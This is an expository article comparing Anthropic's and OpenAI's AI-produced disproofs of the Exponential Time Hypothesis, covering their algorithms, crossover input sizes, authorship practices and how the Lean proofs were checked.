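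After these rounds, the exponent per edge bit is proportional to (1/√2)^ℓ = 1/√(2^ℓ). Since 2^ℓ is about (log₂ m)/540, this factor is about 23/√(log₂ m). A 3-SAT formula has fewer than 3m edge bits, so the running time is 2^O(m/√(log m)). A formula whose clauses have up to k parts has fewer than km edge bits, so the bound becomes 2^O(km/√(log m)), which is the first of the two bounds in Anthropic's theorem.

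If the saving per round is ρ instead of 1/√2, the same calculation gives m/(log m)^c in the exponent, where c = log₂(1/ρ). For ρ = 11/12, c is about 0.126, and the running time is still subexponential. Even the ideal value ρ = 1/2 would give only m/log m. The improvement is limited because each round reduces the number of nodes to its square root, so one more round would require a formula whose number of clauses has about twice as many digits.

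### Formulas with many clauses, and the factor log log n

The first bound refutes ETH only for formulas with few clauses per variable. Anthropic first uses sparsification to split any other formula into at most 2^(εn) sparser ones. Because the algorithm counts satisfying assignments, it must not count any of them twice. Brunner and colleagues state a version of sparsification in which the sparser formulas have no satisfying assignments in common and their counts add up to the count of the original.

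A smaller ε means fewer formulas but more clauses in each. In the best known method for 3-SAT, which goes back to Chris Calabro's 2009 dissertation, each variable occurs in at most Δ clauses, where Δ grows like 1/ε² apart from logarithmic factors. To keep the number of formulas near 2^(n/√(log n)), ε must be about 1/√(log n), which makes Δ roughly log n. The clause network would have on the order of n log n edge bits, so dividing by √(log n) leaves an exponent of n√(log n), which is worse than exhaustive search.

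To disprove ETH alone, one could choose a larger ε. If ε is (log n)^(-1/6), both the number of formulas and the time for each are about 2^(n/(log n)^(1/6)), again apart from log log factors. This is subexponential, although weaker than the published bound. The early follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali that Fortnow lists on Computational Complexity are also simpler but don't achieve the best bound.

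Anthropic gets the better bound from a second network, whose nodes hold variables instead of clauses. This network uses inclusion-exclusion to test that an assignment violates no clause. Each subset of the clauses that the assignment violates counts as +1 if it has an even number of clauses and -1 if it has an odd number, and the test adds up these values over all subsets. If the assignment violates no clause, the only subset is the empty one, so the total is 1. Otherwise, there are as many subsets of even size as of odd size, so the total is 0.

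But marks take up bits, and an assignment may violate many clauses, so the algorithm considers only subsets with up to about n/log Δ marks. This limit doesn't change the total for assignments that violate at most that many clauses, but for those that violate more, the total may no longer be 0.

The algorithm uses parity checks to remove the assignments that violate many clauses. A check is a set of clauses, and an assignment fails it if it violates an odd number of those clauses. A satisfying assignment violates no clauses, so it passes every check. Anthropic gives an explicit family of checks in which every assignment that violates many clauses fails at least a quarter of the checks. Some check in the family must therefore remove at least a quarter of these assignments, and the same argument applies to those that remain. There are at most 2^n of them at the start, so about 2.4n checks are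 enough to remove them all.

The algorithm checks parities instead of counting the violated clauses and rejecting any assignment with too many. A network can only multiply numbers that individual nodes and edges can compute, and no node has access to the whole formula. A parity fits this form because it is a product of signs, one for each clause. Majdoddin also proves that no test based only on the number of violated clauses could replace the checks without considering nearly as many marks as there are clauses.

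The factor log log n comes from the parity checks. A variable occurs in up to Δ clauses, so pointing to one of them takes about log₂ Δ bits. Inclusion-exclusion uses about n/log Δ marks, which together need only O(n) bits for fixed k. The parity checks need O(n) such pointers, so they take O(n log Δ) bits. Δ is near log n, so log Δ is about log log n. The recursion multiplies the total by 1/√(log n), which gives the published exponent, n log log n/√(log n).

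For larger k, the network has O(kn log Δ) edge bits and log Δ grows like k log log n, which explains the k² in the general theorem. Majdoddin shows that the log log n factor would disappear if someone found a sparsification method whose Δ stays bounded as ε shrinks. He argues that it would also disappear if O(n) bits were enough to remove the bad assignments. Anthropic writes in its paper that it doesn't know how to remove the factor.

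### Why the answer is always exact

The algorithm is deterministic. The argument for the groupings uses probability only to prove that a good grouping exists, and the algorithm finds one by testing. For the parity checks, it searches the explicit family and then certifies that no bad assignment passes all the chosen checks.

The identities hold for every setting of the strings, whatever the tables contain. All numbers are integers, so the positive and negative terms cancel without rounding errors. The algorithm divides out the factors h! at the end, leaving no remainder.

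For formulas with many clauses, the second network's value agrees with the true count only modulo 2^(n+1). This is enough to determine the count, because the count is between 0 and 2^n and no two different numbers in that range leave the same remainder.

The running time doesn't depend on luck either. In every network of every round, the faster of the two directions takes no longer than the average of both. In a formula designed to be as hard as possible for the algorithm, the two directions could take equally long, but the bound already allows for that.

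### What is old and what is new

Many of the algorithm's ingredients come from earlier work that Anthropic cites. *Tensor network complexity of multilinear maps* (2022), by Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas, studies how quickly tensor networks can be contracted by merging nodes. In their model, the exponent can't fall below 4/9 on large clique sums. Claude's algorithm merges nodes this way in each network separately.

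The clique sum is close to the graph tensors that Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam studied in *Asymptotic tensor rank of graph tensors* (2019). A graph tensor records which indices the tables share, but not the numbers in them. Its rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write the sum so that each term is a product of separate contributions from the individual tables. A low rank would give a fast algorithm, and Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam proved upper bounds on it. But Majdoddin shows that for a large clique sum every method based on rank has an exponent of at least about 1/2.

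Claude's algorithm doesn't assume the asymptotic rank conjecture. The conjecture, which goes back to Volker Strassen, is that a large class of three-way tables have the lowest rank one could hope for, once one takes many copies together. Andreas Björklund and Kaski proved in 2024 that it can't be true together with the set cover conjecture, another hypothesis about exponential running times. This suggested that tensor methods might help disprove hypotheses like ETH. But assuming the asymptotic rank conjecture could not have replaced the new idea in Claude's algorithm, because the limit of 1/2 applies to asymptotic rank too.

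The signs in the three-bit identity come from the octonions. In 1999, Helena Albuquerque and Shahn Majid described the octonions in a suitable form, giving each unit a three-bit label and each pair of labels a sign. Sparsification and inclusion-exclusion are standard tools in the field.

The algorithm seems new in using an exact identity to split one network into many, so that it can merge each in its own direction. Majdoddin calls this method Signed Network Sums and tests whether it really differs from the older ones. On three tables it has no advantage over rank methods, because a triangle has no crossing diagonals to which the identity could apply.

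The gain doesn't come from the recursion alone, because the construction is already faster than both older methods on four tables. Merging and rank methods each need at least N^4 steps, where N = 2^λ is the number of possible strings on an edge. The octonion identity reduces the crossing from 2λ bits to 11λ/6, and including the two remaining edges between the rows gives N^(23/6), or about N^3.83, steps. This assumes that multiplying two n × n matrices takes little more than n² steps, which nobody has proved. With the best known methods for matrix multiplication, a variant of the construction takes about N^3.93 steps, still below N^4.

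The idea also works outside Anthropic's construction. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) disproves ETH using tensors of fixed order (a fixed number of tables), although its bound is weaker than Anthropic's.

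## How Anthropic's proof compares with OpenAI's

OpenAI's disproof gives the same running time as Anthropic's, and both algorithms count satisfying assignments, but their central steps differ. Claude's algorithm rewrites the sum for a formula as many sums that each take less computation. OpenAI's main algorithm computes sums for altered versions of the formula, which are easier to evaluate, and derives the count from them.

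### OpenAI's release

The ETH paper was one of three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The others were in harmonic analysis (local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture) and physics (the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". To turn them into scientific understanding, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups of readers. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's partners for the ETH paper are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams.

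OpenAI released 712 papers at once on 6 October. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow mentions complaints that the papers were badly written. OpenAI says it is changing its release process in response to feedback from academics.

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* is 67 pages long, according to Hermes (2026) in *ETH Is Dead*. Dias and Lima (2026), who studied the paper closely in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, similarly refer to its "sixty-page proof". The bibliography of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates the preprint 17 October and its revision 25 October. Dias and Lima write that OpenAI posted the paper on 17 October, but this is more likely the date of the first draft, since OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Either way, OpenAI announced a revised version.

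### The two theorems

OpenAI's main theorem, as Dias and Lima restate it, is that for every fixed k, a deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), up to a factor polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. The theorem also gives a smaller exponent, O(n/√(log n)), for formulas with at most a fixed number of clauses per variable.

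Anthropic's theorem also covers every k, and its two bounds have the same exponents as OpenAI's for fixed k. Anthropic's general bound has an explicit factor of k² in the exponent, while the constant hidden in the O of OpenAI's bound may depend on k in any way. OpenAI's theorem would still be true if that constant grew like 2^(2^k).

Anthropic's bound therefore also applies to formulas whose clause length k grows with n. Its exponent remains a vanishing fraction of n as long as k grows more slowly than (log n)^(1/4)/√(log log n). This makes the bound only slightly more general, because with logarithms to base 2 that expression is only 4 at n = 2^65,536.

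OpenAI's theorem is also stronger because it limits the algorithm to polynomial memory. Anthropic's abstract includes no such limit, and Claude's algorithm uses tables with far more than polynomially many entries. ETH concerns only running time, so neither difference affects the refutation.

### Counting by interpolation

Most of OpenAI's paper develops an algorithm based on interpolation, which means reconstructing a polynomial from information about it at a few points. Dias and Lima explain the method with a three-variable example. It also works on the formula from the start,

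(x or y or w) and (not x or z or u),

which has 24 satisfying assignments. With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false:

1 - (1 - x)(1 - y)(1 - w) and 1 - x(1 - z)(1 - u).

Multiplying the two polynomials and adding up the products over all 32 assignments gives 24. If the clauses shared no variable, one could add up each polynomial separately and multiply the totals, which is much faster for a large formula, but these clauses share x.

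The algorithm introduces a number T and replaces x with (1 - T)x + Tz, but only in the second clause. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 z has fully replaced x in that clause, so the formula splits into two independent parts. For other values of T the sum no longer counts anything, but it is still a simple function of T, which in this example is 24 + 4T.

The algorithm isn't given this expression, but it can easily compute the sum at T = 1, where the first polynomial equals 1 for seven of the eight values of x, y and w, and the second equals 1 for all four values of z and u. The sum is 7 × 4 = 28. To find the sum at T = 0, the algorithm also needs the slope of the line, which is the number of assignments that satisfy the first clause and have x true and z and u false. There are four of these, so the count is 28 - 4 = 24.

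The slope is harder to compute than the value because it involves x, z and u together, which links the two parts again. This hardly matters in this example, but in a large formula the polynomial in T has a high degree, and the algorithm needs many higher derivatives as well as the slope.

It also can't remove every link in a large formula. For each chosen value of T, it divides the variables into r groups of at most 2n/r variables. A clause may depend on variables outside its group only through a few sums, such as the number of true variables in another group. Once the algorithm fixes all these sums, the groups are independent, so it does the count for each group separately. It repeats this for every combination of values.

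There are three costs to balance:

- Counting within a group takes up to 2^(2n/r) steps, so more groups make this cheaper.
- The algorithm uses about 2n/(r log n) sums. The number of values each can take is at most a small power of n, so the exponent for trying all combinations is proportional to n/r.
- If the replacements have degree d in T and each variable occurs at most three times, the full polynomial has degree at most 3nd. With p values of T, the algorithm needs about 3nd/p derivatives at each, and the exponent for computing them is about n(d/p) log(p/d).

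In OpenAI's construction, d is near √(log n), p is near log n/log log n and r is near √(log n)/(log log n)². All three exponents are then of order n(log log n)²/√(log n). The resulting bound is subexponential, but its exponent is larger than the one in the main theorem by a factor of log log n.

The square root in this bound comes from balancing d/p against 1/r. Apart from log log factors, d and r are both about √(log n) and p is about log n, so the two ratios are equal. In Claude's algorithm, the square root instead arises because each round multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2 while reducing the number of nodes to its square root.

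### Copies and parity checks

The two proofs are much closer in how they prepare a formula. Claude's algorithm gives every occurrence of a variable its own copy and tests that the copies agree. OpenAI's interpolation algorithm also makes copies, but ties them together with extra clauses:

(not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃) and ... and (not x_s or x₁).

If one copy is true, the next must be true, and so on around the cycle, so all copies have the same value. Each copy occurs once in an original clause and twice in the cycle, so no variable occurs more than three times, which keeps the degree of the polynomial low.

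Formulas with many clauses cause the same difficulty for both methods. With sparsification alone, Claude's clause network would give an exponent of only about n/(log n)^(1/6), ignoring log log factors.

OpenAI gets the same power of log n from the simpler form of its algorithm, in which every clause has its own polynomial. For general k, Dias and Lima give the exponent of that form as n(log log n)^(k+1)/(log n)^(1/(2k)), so the denominator is (log n)^(1/6) for 3-SAT.

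Both companies' models got around this the same way, by using parity checks instead of handling every clause separately. In OpenAI's version, the checks come from error-correcting codes and become polynomial equations modulo 2. With them, the interpolation algorithm reaches n(log log n)²/√(log n) for every formula. The overlap is striking, although sparsification and error-correcting codes are standard tools and would be natural choices for this problem.

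### OpenAI's Appendix D

OpenAI proves the bounds in its main theorem only in Appendix D, with an algorithm that is more like Claude's. Dias and Lima describe it as a recursive contraction of Boolean tensor networks "with two-adic Hermite recovery". Hermite interpolation uses derivatives as well as values, as in the example above. In two-adic arithmetic, two numbers are close if a high power of 2 divides their difference. The algorithm presumably determines the count modulo a high power of 2, as Claude's does for formulas with many clauses.

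The bounds are also similar. Both algorithms have a factor of log log n in the exponent for general formulas, but not for formulas with few clauses per variable. Extra clauses may therefore slow the algorithm in Appendix D in much the same way as they slow Claude's.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also analyses the main text and Appendix D as two separate algorithms. The main text alone gives a complete disproof of ETH, but it does not prove the theorem as OpenAI states it.

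Anthropic's best bound also depends on an appendix, since it uses the partition identity in Appendix B. But that identity fits into the same recursion as the octonion identity, whereas OpenAI's Appendix D replaces the algorithm. The interpolation in OpenAI's main text already gives a better bound than Anthropic's octonion identity.

### Two ideas

The two proofs share much of their machinery but rest on different ideas. Claude's algorithm uses an identity that holds exactly for the original sum, and it gets its speedup by merging each of the resulting networks in its own direction. OpenAI's interpolation algorithm has no such identity. It gets its speedup by moving to values of T where the formula nearly splits into independent groups, and must then recover the original count from the results at those values.

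For Appendix D the case is less obvious, because both algorithms contract tensor networks recursively. The best evidence comes from Majdoddin, who worked from both papers. He defines a class of "rewrite-and-merge" algorithms that contains Claude's recursion and his own improvements to it. He proves that if an algorithm in this class arranges the nodes in grids, as Claude's does, its exponent per edge bit is at least 1/log₂ K on a network with K nodes. For sparse formulas, this rules out any exponent much below n/log n.

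Majdoddin places OpenAI's algorithm outside the class because the size at which it becomes faster depends differently on how much time it has to save. If Appendix D were Claude's recursion in other notation, his limit would apply to it. This is one researcher's classification, though, and he wrote the paper with help from Claude models. He also calls signed network sums the model of both refutations, so he evidently considers them related in some way.

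Interpolation also has limits, for an unrelated reason. In the example, x has the weight 1 - T in the second clause. Such a weight must be 1 at T = 0 and 0 wherever the algorithm cuts the link, but a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere can be zero at only a few points. Dias and Lima use this to prove that the simpler form of the algorithm needs time at least 2^(c√n), for some constant c > 0, on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable.

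This holds in a model of computation that matches how OpenAI's algorithm evaluates the sums. The algorithm needs at least 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) steps even for a formula whose clauses form a simple chain, although other methods can easily count the solutions of such a formula. These limits don't cover Appendix D or the version with parity checks.

So the known limit for interpolation is much lower than the one for Claude's recursion. It does not rule out a much faster algorithm of the same kind, but nobody has found one, and there may be other obstacles.

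Shiva Kintali also considered interpolation the core of OpenAI's proof. The abstract of his simplified version, which Cook quotes, lists its ingredients as "sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation" and does not mention tensor networks.

The table sets out the main points of comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for k-SAT | O(n log log n/√(log n)), dependence on k unspecified | O(k²n log log n/√(log n)) |
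| Memory | Polynomial | No limit in the abstract |
| Copies of a variable | Cycle of two-part clauses | Chain of equality tests |
| Central step | Interpolation from values and derivatives | Exact identity that splits one network into many |
| Tensor networks | In Appendix D | Throughout |
| Source of the best bound | Separate algorithm in Appendix D | Better identity in Appendix B |
| Formulas with many clauses | Sparsification and parity checks | Sparsification and parity checks |
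| Stated size for beating exhaustive search | None | More than 2^8000 clauses |
| Named author | OpenAI | Claude |

### How readable the papers are

On 21 October, before either disproof was public, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that Claude may not prove theorems as well as OpenAI's unreleased model, but it does "a better job writing them up". He was presumably referring to publicly available versions of Claude, not the internal model that found the 3-SAT algorithm.

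Both models reached the same bound, so the ETH papers give no sign that Claude is the weaker prover. On the writing, some evidence supports Fortnow. Anthropic's paper builds on one recursion, while OpenAI's develops interpolation in two forms and then proves its main theorem by another method. Dias and Lima thought it worthwhile to explain the interpolation algorithm in plain language and to separate the parts of the proof that "carry the weight" from those that are "engineering".

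Anthropic also gives an input size below which its bound is no better than exhaustive search. OpenAI gives no constants, so Dias and Lima had to extract them from the proof in Appendix D.

People at Anthropic worked with Claude on the paper's presentation, so the paper doesn't show how Claude writes on its own. Its long bibliography helps readers place the argument in the literature but doesn't make the argument easier to follow.

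In a 28 October post on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's exposition rather than either company's paper. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted what they call an elementary refutation of ETH.

People also write proofs that are hard to read. In 1985 Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when Sipser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow couldn't give any. A proof in Lean can likewise leave readers without an intuition for why it works, even though every step has been checked.

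Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, had a similar reaction to an earlier OpenAI proof, which settled a question he had left open in 2016. He presumed it was correct, partly because there was supposed to be a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest the proof.

### Who signs the papers

OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended the practice in May 2026, after the company published a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports his argument that the result was an achievement of all of OpenAI, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow agreed with him about this paper but expected harder cases.

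Anthropic names Claude as the author of its paper, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* cites "Claude (Anthropic)". Most publishers would not accept an AI author. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. A company can, so OpenAI's use of its own name fits the existing rules more easily, but only Anthropic's byline shows that a model found the proof.

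Researchers who use AI in their own work usually publish it under their own names. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* acknowledges help from ChatGPT and Claude in exploring proof ideas and refining the text, and its authors take full responsibility for the content. Majdoddin does the same, even though Claude models searched for proofs, developed them and drafted his paper under his direction.

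## When the algorithm would beat older ones

Suppose an algorithm tries all assignments on every formula with fewer than 10^100 variables and switches to a faster method above that size. It can still run in time 2^o(n), because the definition concerns only behavior as n grows without bound. But nobody could ever give it a formula large enough to use the faster method, because the formula would need more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe.

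The crossover point is the number of variables above which a new algorithm's proved time bound is lower than an older one's. Anthropic's abstract gives the running time only as 2^o(n), with no crossover point, but several researchers calculated crossover points within days of the release.

### What the hidden constant does

The bound for arbitrary 3-SAT formulas is 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), and the O hides a constant C. With logarithms to base 2, and L for log₂ n, the exponent is n × C log₂ L/√L. Exhaustive search has the exponent n, so the new bound is better when

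C log₂ L < √L.

For C = 1, the two sides are equal at L = 16, where both are 4. The crossover point is therefore 2^16 = 65,536 variables. The best older algorithm takes time 2^(0.386n), and to beat it the bound has to satisfy C log₂ L < 0.386√L. For C = 1, this holds only above about L = 560. Larger constants push both crossover points up quickly:

| C | Beats 2^n above | Beats 2^(0.386n) above |
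|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^16 variables | about 2^560 |
| 2 | 2^256 | about 2^3,800 |
| 10 | about 2^20,500 | about 2^210,000 |

These figures illustrate how the constant affects the crossover point and are not the thresholds of either company's algorithm. The constant has such a large effect because L appears under a square root. If C doubles, √L must at least double, so L at least quadruples and the crossover point rises to at least its fourth power.

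The threshold also depends on the base of the logarithm. Dias and Lima made a similar table for OpenAI's bound using natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does. For C = 10, they find that the bound beats exhaustive search above 10^3517 variables, or about 2^11,700 instead of 2^20,500.

Even a low crossover point would not make an algorithm practical. With C = 1, the new bound matches that of exhaustive search at 65,536 variables, where both are 2^65,536 steps.

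### Anthropic's algorithm

Majdoddin calculated the crossover points of Claude's algorithm from the recursion, first finding how many rounds it takes to beat the older algorithm and then how many clauses those rounds require. More rounds require a larger network and therefore more clauses.

For formulas with one clause per variable (m = n), exhaustive search takes 2^m steps. The clause network has fewer than 3m edge bits, so the algorithm's exponent per edge bit has to fall below 1/3 to beat exhaustive search. Four rounds bring it to 0.32, with K = 2^894 nodes. Anthropic's translation needs about K^9 clauses, so the algorithm would overtake exhaustive search at about 2^8046 clauses. This matches the condition in Anthropic's paper that log m has to exceed 8000.

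An older counting algorithm by Peng, Sheng and Xiao is faster than exhaustive search, taking about 2^(0.528m) steps. To beat it, the new algorithm needs an exponent per edge bit below 0.528/3 = 0.176. Five rounds give 0.23, which is too high. Six rounds give 0.16, with 2^3,762 nodes, but raise the crossover point to 2^33,858 clauses.

Majdoddin then lowered the crossover points by changing details of the construction, and proved that each change works. The second column below is for one clause per variable, and the third is for 4.26 clauses per variable, near the density at which random 3-SAT formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

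| Change | 1 clause per variable | 4.26 clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| None (Anthropic's construction) | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^552,042 clauses |
| Smaller groups in each round | 2^28,761 | 2^246,356 |
| Smaller starting network | 2^22,264 | 2^197,966 |
| Merging instead of direct evaluation at the start | 2^5,396 | 2^51,204 |
| Exact count of edge bits | 2^1,538 | 2^47,986 |
| Better clustering of the clauses | 2^417 | 2^10,766 |

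Merging at the start saves the most when there is one clause per variable. With fast matrix multiplication, it lowers the starting exponent from 1 to about 0.51, which saves two rounds. Each round roughly doubles log₂ K, so the number in the exponent of the crossover point falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Counting edge bits exactly gives 3m - n instead of 3m, which is a third fewer with one clause per variable but makes little difference at 4.26 clauses per variable. In the sparser case, better clustering reduces the number of clauses needed for a network of K nodes from K^9 to about K^2.4.

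The final value of 2^417 is about 10^126, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. All these figures use only the leading term of the time bound. The omitted terms are positive, so the true crossover points can only be higher, although the difference should be negligible at such sizes. Szeider evaluated Anthropic's recursion separately in an addendum to his note on OpenAI's algorithm. He found that it beats exhaustive search at 2^275,616 clauses when there are five clauses per variable, and Majdoddin's model gives the same number.

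The crossover point is much higher for arbitrary 3-SAT formulas. Majdoddin compares the algorithm with a deterministic one that decides satisfiability in time 2^(0.4092n). The original crossover point is 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and he estimates that his changes lower it to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). A computer could store that number in about a gigabyte, but it could not store a formula with that many variables.

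The parity checks account for most of the network's edge bits. With them, the network has about 1,270 edge bits per variable by Majdoddin's sharper count, and over 8,000 by the inequalities in Anthropic's paper. The clause network for one clause per variable has two edge bits per variable. Even by the sharper count, the new algorithm beats the older one only if its exponent per edge bit is below 0.4092/1,270, or about 0.0003.

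### The limit for grid algorithms

Majdoddin shows that no algorithm of the grid type can beat the older algorithm on arbitrary 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The grid type includes Claude's recursion and variants of it that use other grids or other exact identities.

The argument works for any identity. Let e(K) be the best possible exponent per edge bit on K nodes, and consider a grid with a rows and b columns. Every identity has a piece that uses nearly the full number of bits between the rows and a piece that uses nearly the full number between the columns. The algorithm multiplies out the identities, so every mixture of pieces occurs in some network, including one with the first kind of piece in a fraction θ of the places and the second kind in the rest.

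If the algorithm merges the rows of this network, it still has to solve a problem on a nodes with about a fraction θ of the bits. If it merges the columns, it has a problem on b nodes with the remaining fraction. For the θ that makes both equally expensive, the cost gives

1/e(ab) ≤ 1/e(a) + 1/e(b).

When the numbers of nodes multiply, the reciprocals of the exponents at best add, so 1/e(K) can grow no faster than log₂ K.

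An exponent below 0.0003 requires log₂ K to be at least about 3,100. A network of K nodes needs at least about K² variables, so the crossover point is at least 2^6,200 variables, or roughly 2^6,000.

The limit again uses only leading terms and depends on the estimate of 1,270 edge bits per variable. A way to turn formulas into networks with fewer edge bits per variable would lower it. The crossover point of 2^417 applies only to formulas with one clause per variable, so it does not conflict with this limit.

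An algorithm whose exponent fell like a power of K would escape the limit. For example, if e(K) were K^(-0.1), the same calculation would put the crossover point at most at about 2^234. Majdoddin argues that an algorithm of this general kind would need identities that link three or more of the merged groups at once. Nobody has found suitable identities, and he gives reasons why even these might not be enough.

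### OpenAI's algorithm

Szeider, of TU Wien, asked at what input size OpenAI's algorithm stops being exhaustive search. He took the parameter choices and tests from OpenAI's paper, calculated with exact integers, and published the script. The algorithm in the main text is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The one in Appendix D is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. He did not assess whether the proof is correct.

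These sizes are only lower limits on the crossover points against exhaustive search, because an algorithm can stop trying all assignments long before its proved bound beats 2^n. They apply to the algorithms as OpenAI wrote them, and other parameters might give smaller sizes.

Dias and Lima extracted constants from Appendix D that show how large a formula must be for the bound to become useful. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time falls below 2^n only when the variables and clauses together number more than about 2^(10^9). For random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, the constant C is about 600,000, and the bound beats exhaustive search only above 2^(5.3 × 10^11) variables.

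OpenAI's crossover points are thus far higher than Anthropic's, although the two bounds have the same form. For formulas with one clause per variable, Majdoddin estimates that Appendix D would beat the best older algorithms at about 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses, compared with 2^33,858 for Anthropic's original construction. Improvements that he considers justified but has not proved would reduce OpenAI's figure to about 2^370,000.

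Majdoddin's estimate also leaves out a condition in Appendix D that, read literally, holds only when the input size is at least 2^(2^85). He argues that the condition only serves to make certain small factors negligible, which they already are at much smaller sizes. V. Tulsyan, who wrote another note on the crossover points, treats the condition as part of the proof.

### Is such a result worth having?

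In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) sees the disproof as a sign that the field has forgotten the problem it set out to solve. He traces this to 1965, when Jack Edmonds found a fast algorithm for computing a maximum matching, the largest set of edges in a graph that share no endpoints. To explain why his method was better than listing every matching, Edmonds called an algorithm "good" if its running time on every input stays below a suitable function of the input's size.

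Edmonds also warned that a rigid criterion could hold back useful algorithms. One of his examples was the simplex method for linear programming, since nobody knew how "good" it was in his sense. Later theorists still made polynomial time the standard, even though an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps meets it and is useless. Recht thinks this standard encourages "galactic algorithms", which nobody could ever run, and has left complexity theory with results "unmoored from the realities of computation".

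Recht asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's algorithm and reports that it is exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 10^(10^25) variables. That number is close to 2^(2^85), so ChatGPT probably relied on the literal reading of the condition in Appendix D. Szeider's thresholds are much lower, but Recht's argument works just as well with them.

He is right that the algorithm has no practical use, and neither company claims otherwise. But if that is an objection to the theorem, it applies equally to the hypothesis. ETH required only that 3-SAT take at least about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, however small. With c = 10^-12, it would have allowed an algorithm that takes about 2^(n/10^12) steps, which is hardly any work even for a billion variables. So ETH never guaranteed that 3-SAT was hard at practical sizes, and disproving it doesn't require an algorithm that is fast at those sizes.

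While researchers believed ETH, searching for a subexponential 3-SAT algorithm looked hopeless. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that they studied the hypothesis because it implied many other hardness results. Now they have to ask how far below 2^n the running time for 3-SAT can go. Brunner and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis as the new barrier, and the new algorithms are far from refuting it.

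Another response is to rely less on hypotheses. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), the refutations "only underline the importance of unconditional lower bounds", which are limits that researchers can prove without assuming a conjecture. One approach uses Boolean circuits. A circuit with on the order of T log T gates can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps, so proving that a problem needs large circuits also proves that it needs a lot of time. These limits are usually asymptotic too, so Recht could make the same complaint about them.

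The crossover calculations address part of that complaint because they use actual input sizes. In the four days after Anthropic's release, the crossover point for one clause per variable fell from 2^33,858 to 2^417, so a first estimate can be a poor guide to what an idea can achieve. For arbitrary formulas, the limit of about 2^6000 means that better constants alone will not make the grid method faster than older algorithms at input sizes a computer can handle.

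## How the proofs were checked

To check a Lean proof written by an AI model, reviewers compile the files, list the axioms they use, and compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. They can do all of this without following the argument, so someone also has to work through the paper to understand why the theorem holds. Volunteers did much of the work on the Lean files within two weeks of the release. Understanding the papers is taking longer, and several researchers have meanwhile written shorter proofs.

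### Compiling the files

When Lean compiles a proof, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step, whether a person or a model wrote it. The kernel could contain a bug, so careful users also replay the proof in an independently written checker.

*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that volunteers had done this for both companies' proofs by 7 November. A week before the ETH announcements, Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, had predicted that people would find some bugs in Lean. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he worries more that someone will code a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the intended one. For ETH, he is surely right to worry more about that. A bug would matter only if it had let a false step through in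 both proofs, which have different central arguments, and the independent checkers had accepted the false steps too.

Anyone who wants to repeat the compilation needs the right version of Lean. A website tested its 26 Lean files in November, following a set of questions from the Xena Project, a Lean blog. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but two no longer compiled under the newest Lean release.

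### Listing the axioms

A Lean author can declare new axioms. With an axiom that ETH is false, the disproof would take one line, and the kernel would accept it. The keyword "sorry" has a similar effect, because it lets an author skip a proof and fill it in later. Lean can print the list of axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics in Lean needs only three:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
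- *Classical.choice*: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- *Quot.sound*: if one treats equivalent objects as the same, they become equal.

None of these is about computation, so none could contain a hidden assumption about how fast an algorithm runs. *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), a proof about circuits for the same logic problem, includes an audit confirming that the proof uses only these three.

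The printed list of axioms can change even when the proof does not. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem that depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different proof of a minor fact in the library. This change is harmless, but an unfamiliar fourth axiom would need an explanation.

This step is still necessary even after a proof has been replayed, because a checker can only confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms the author used. Alkan doesn't list the axioms for either ETH proof, but anyone who has compiled the files can print them with one command.

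### Reading the formal statement

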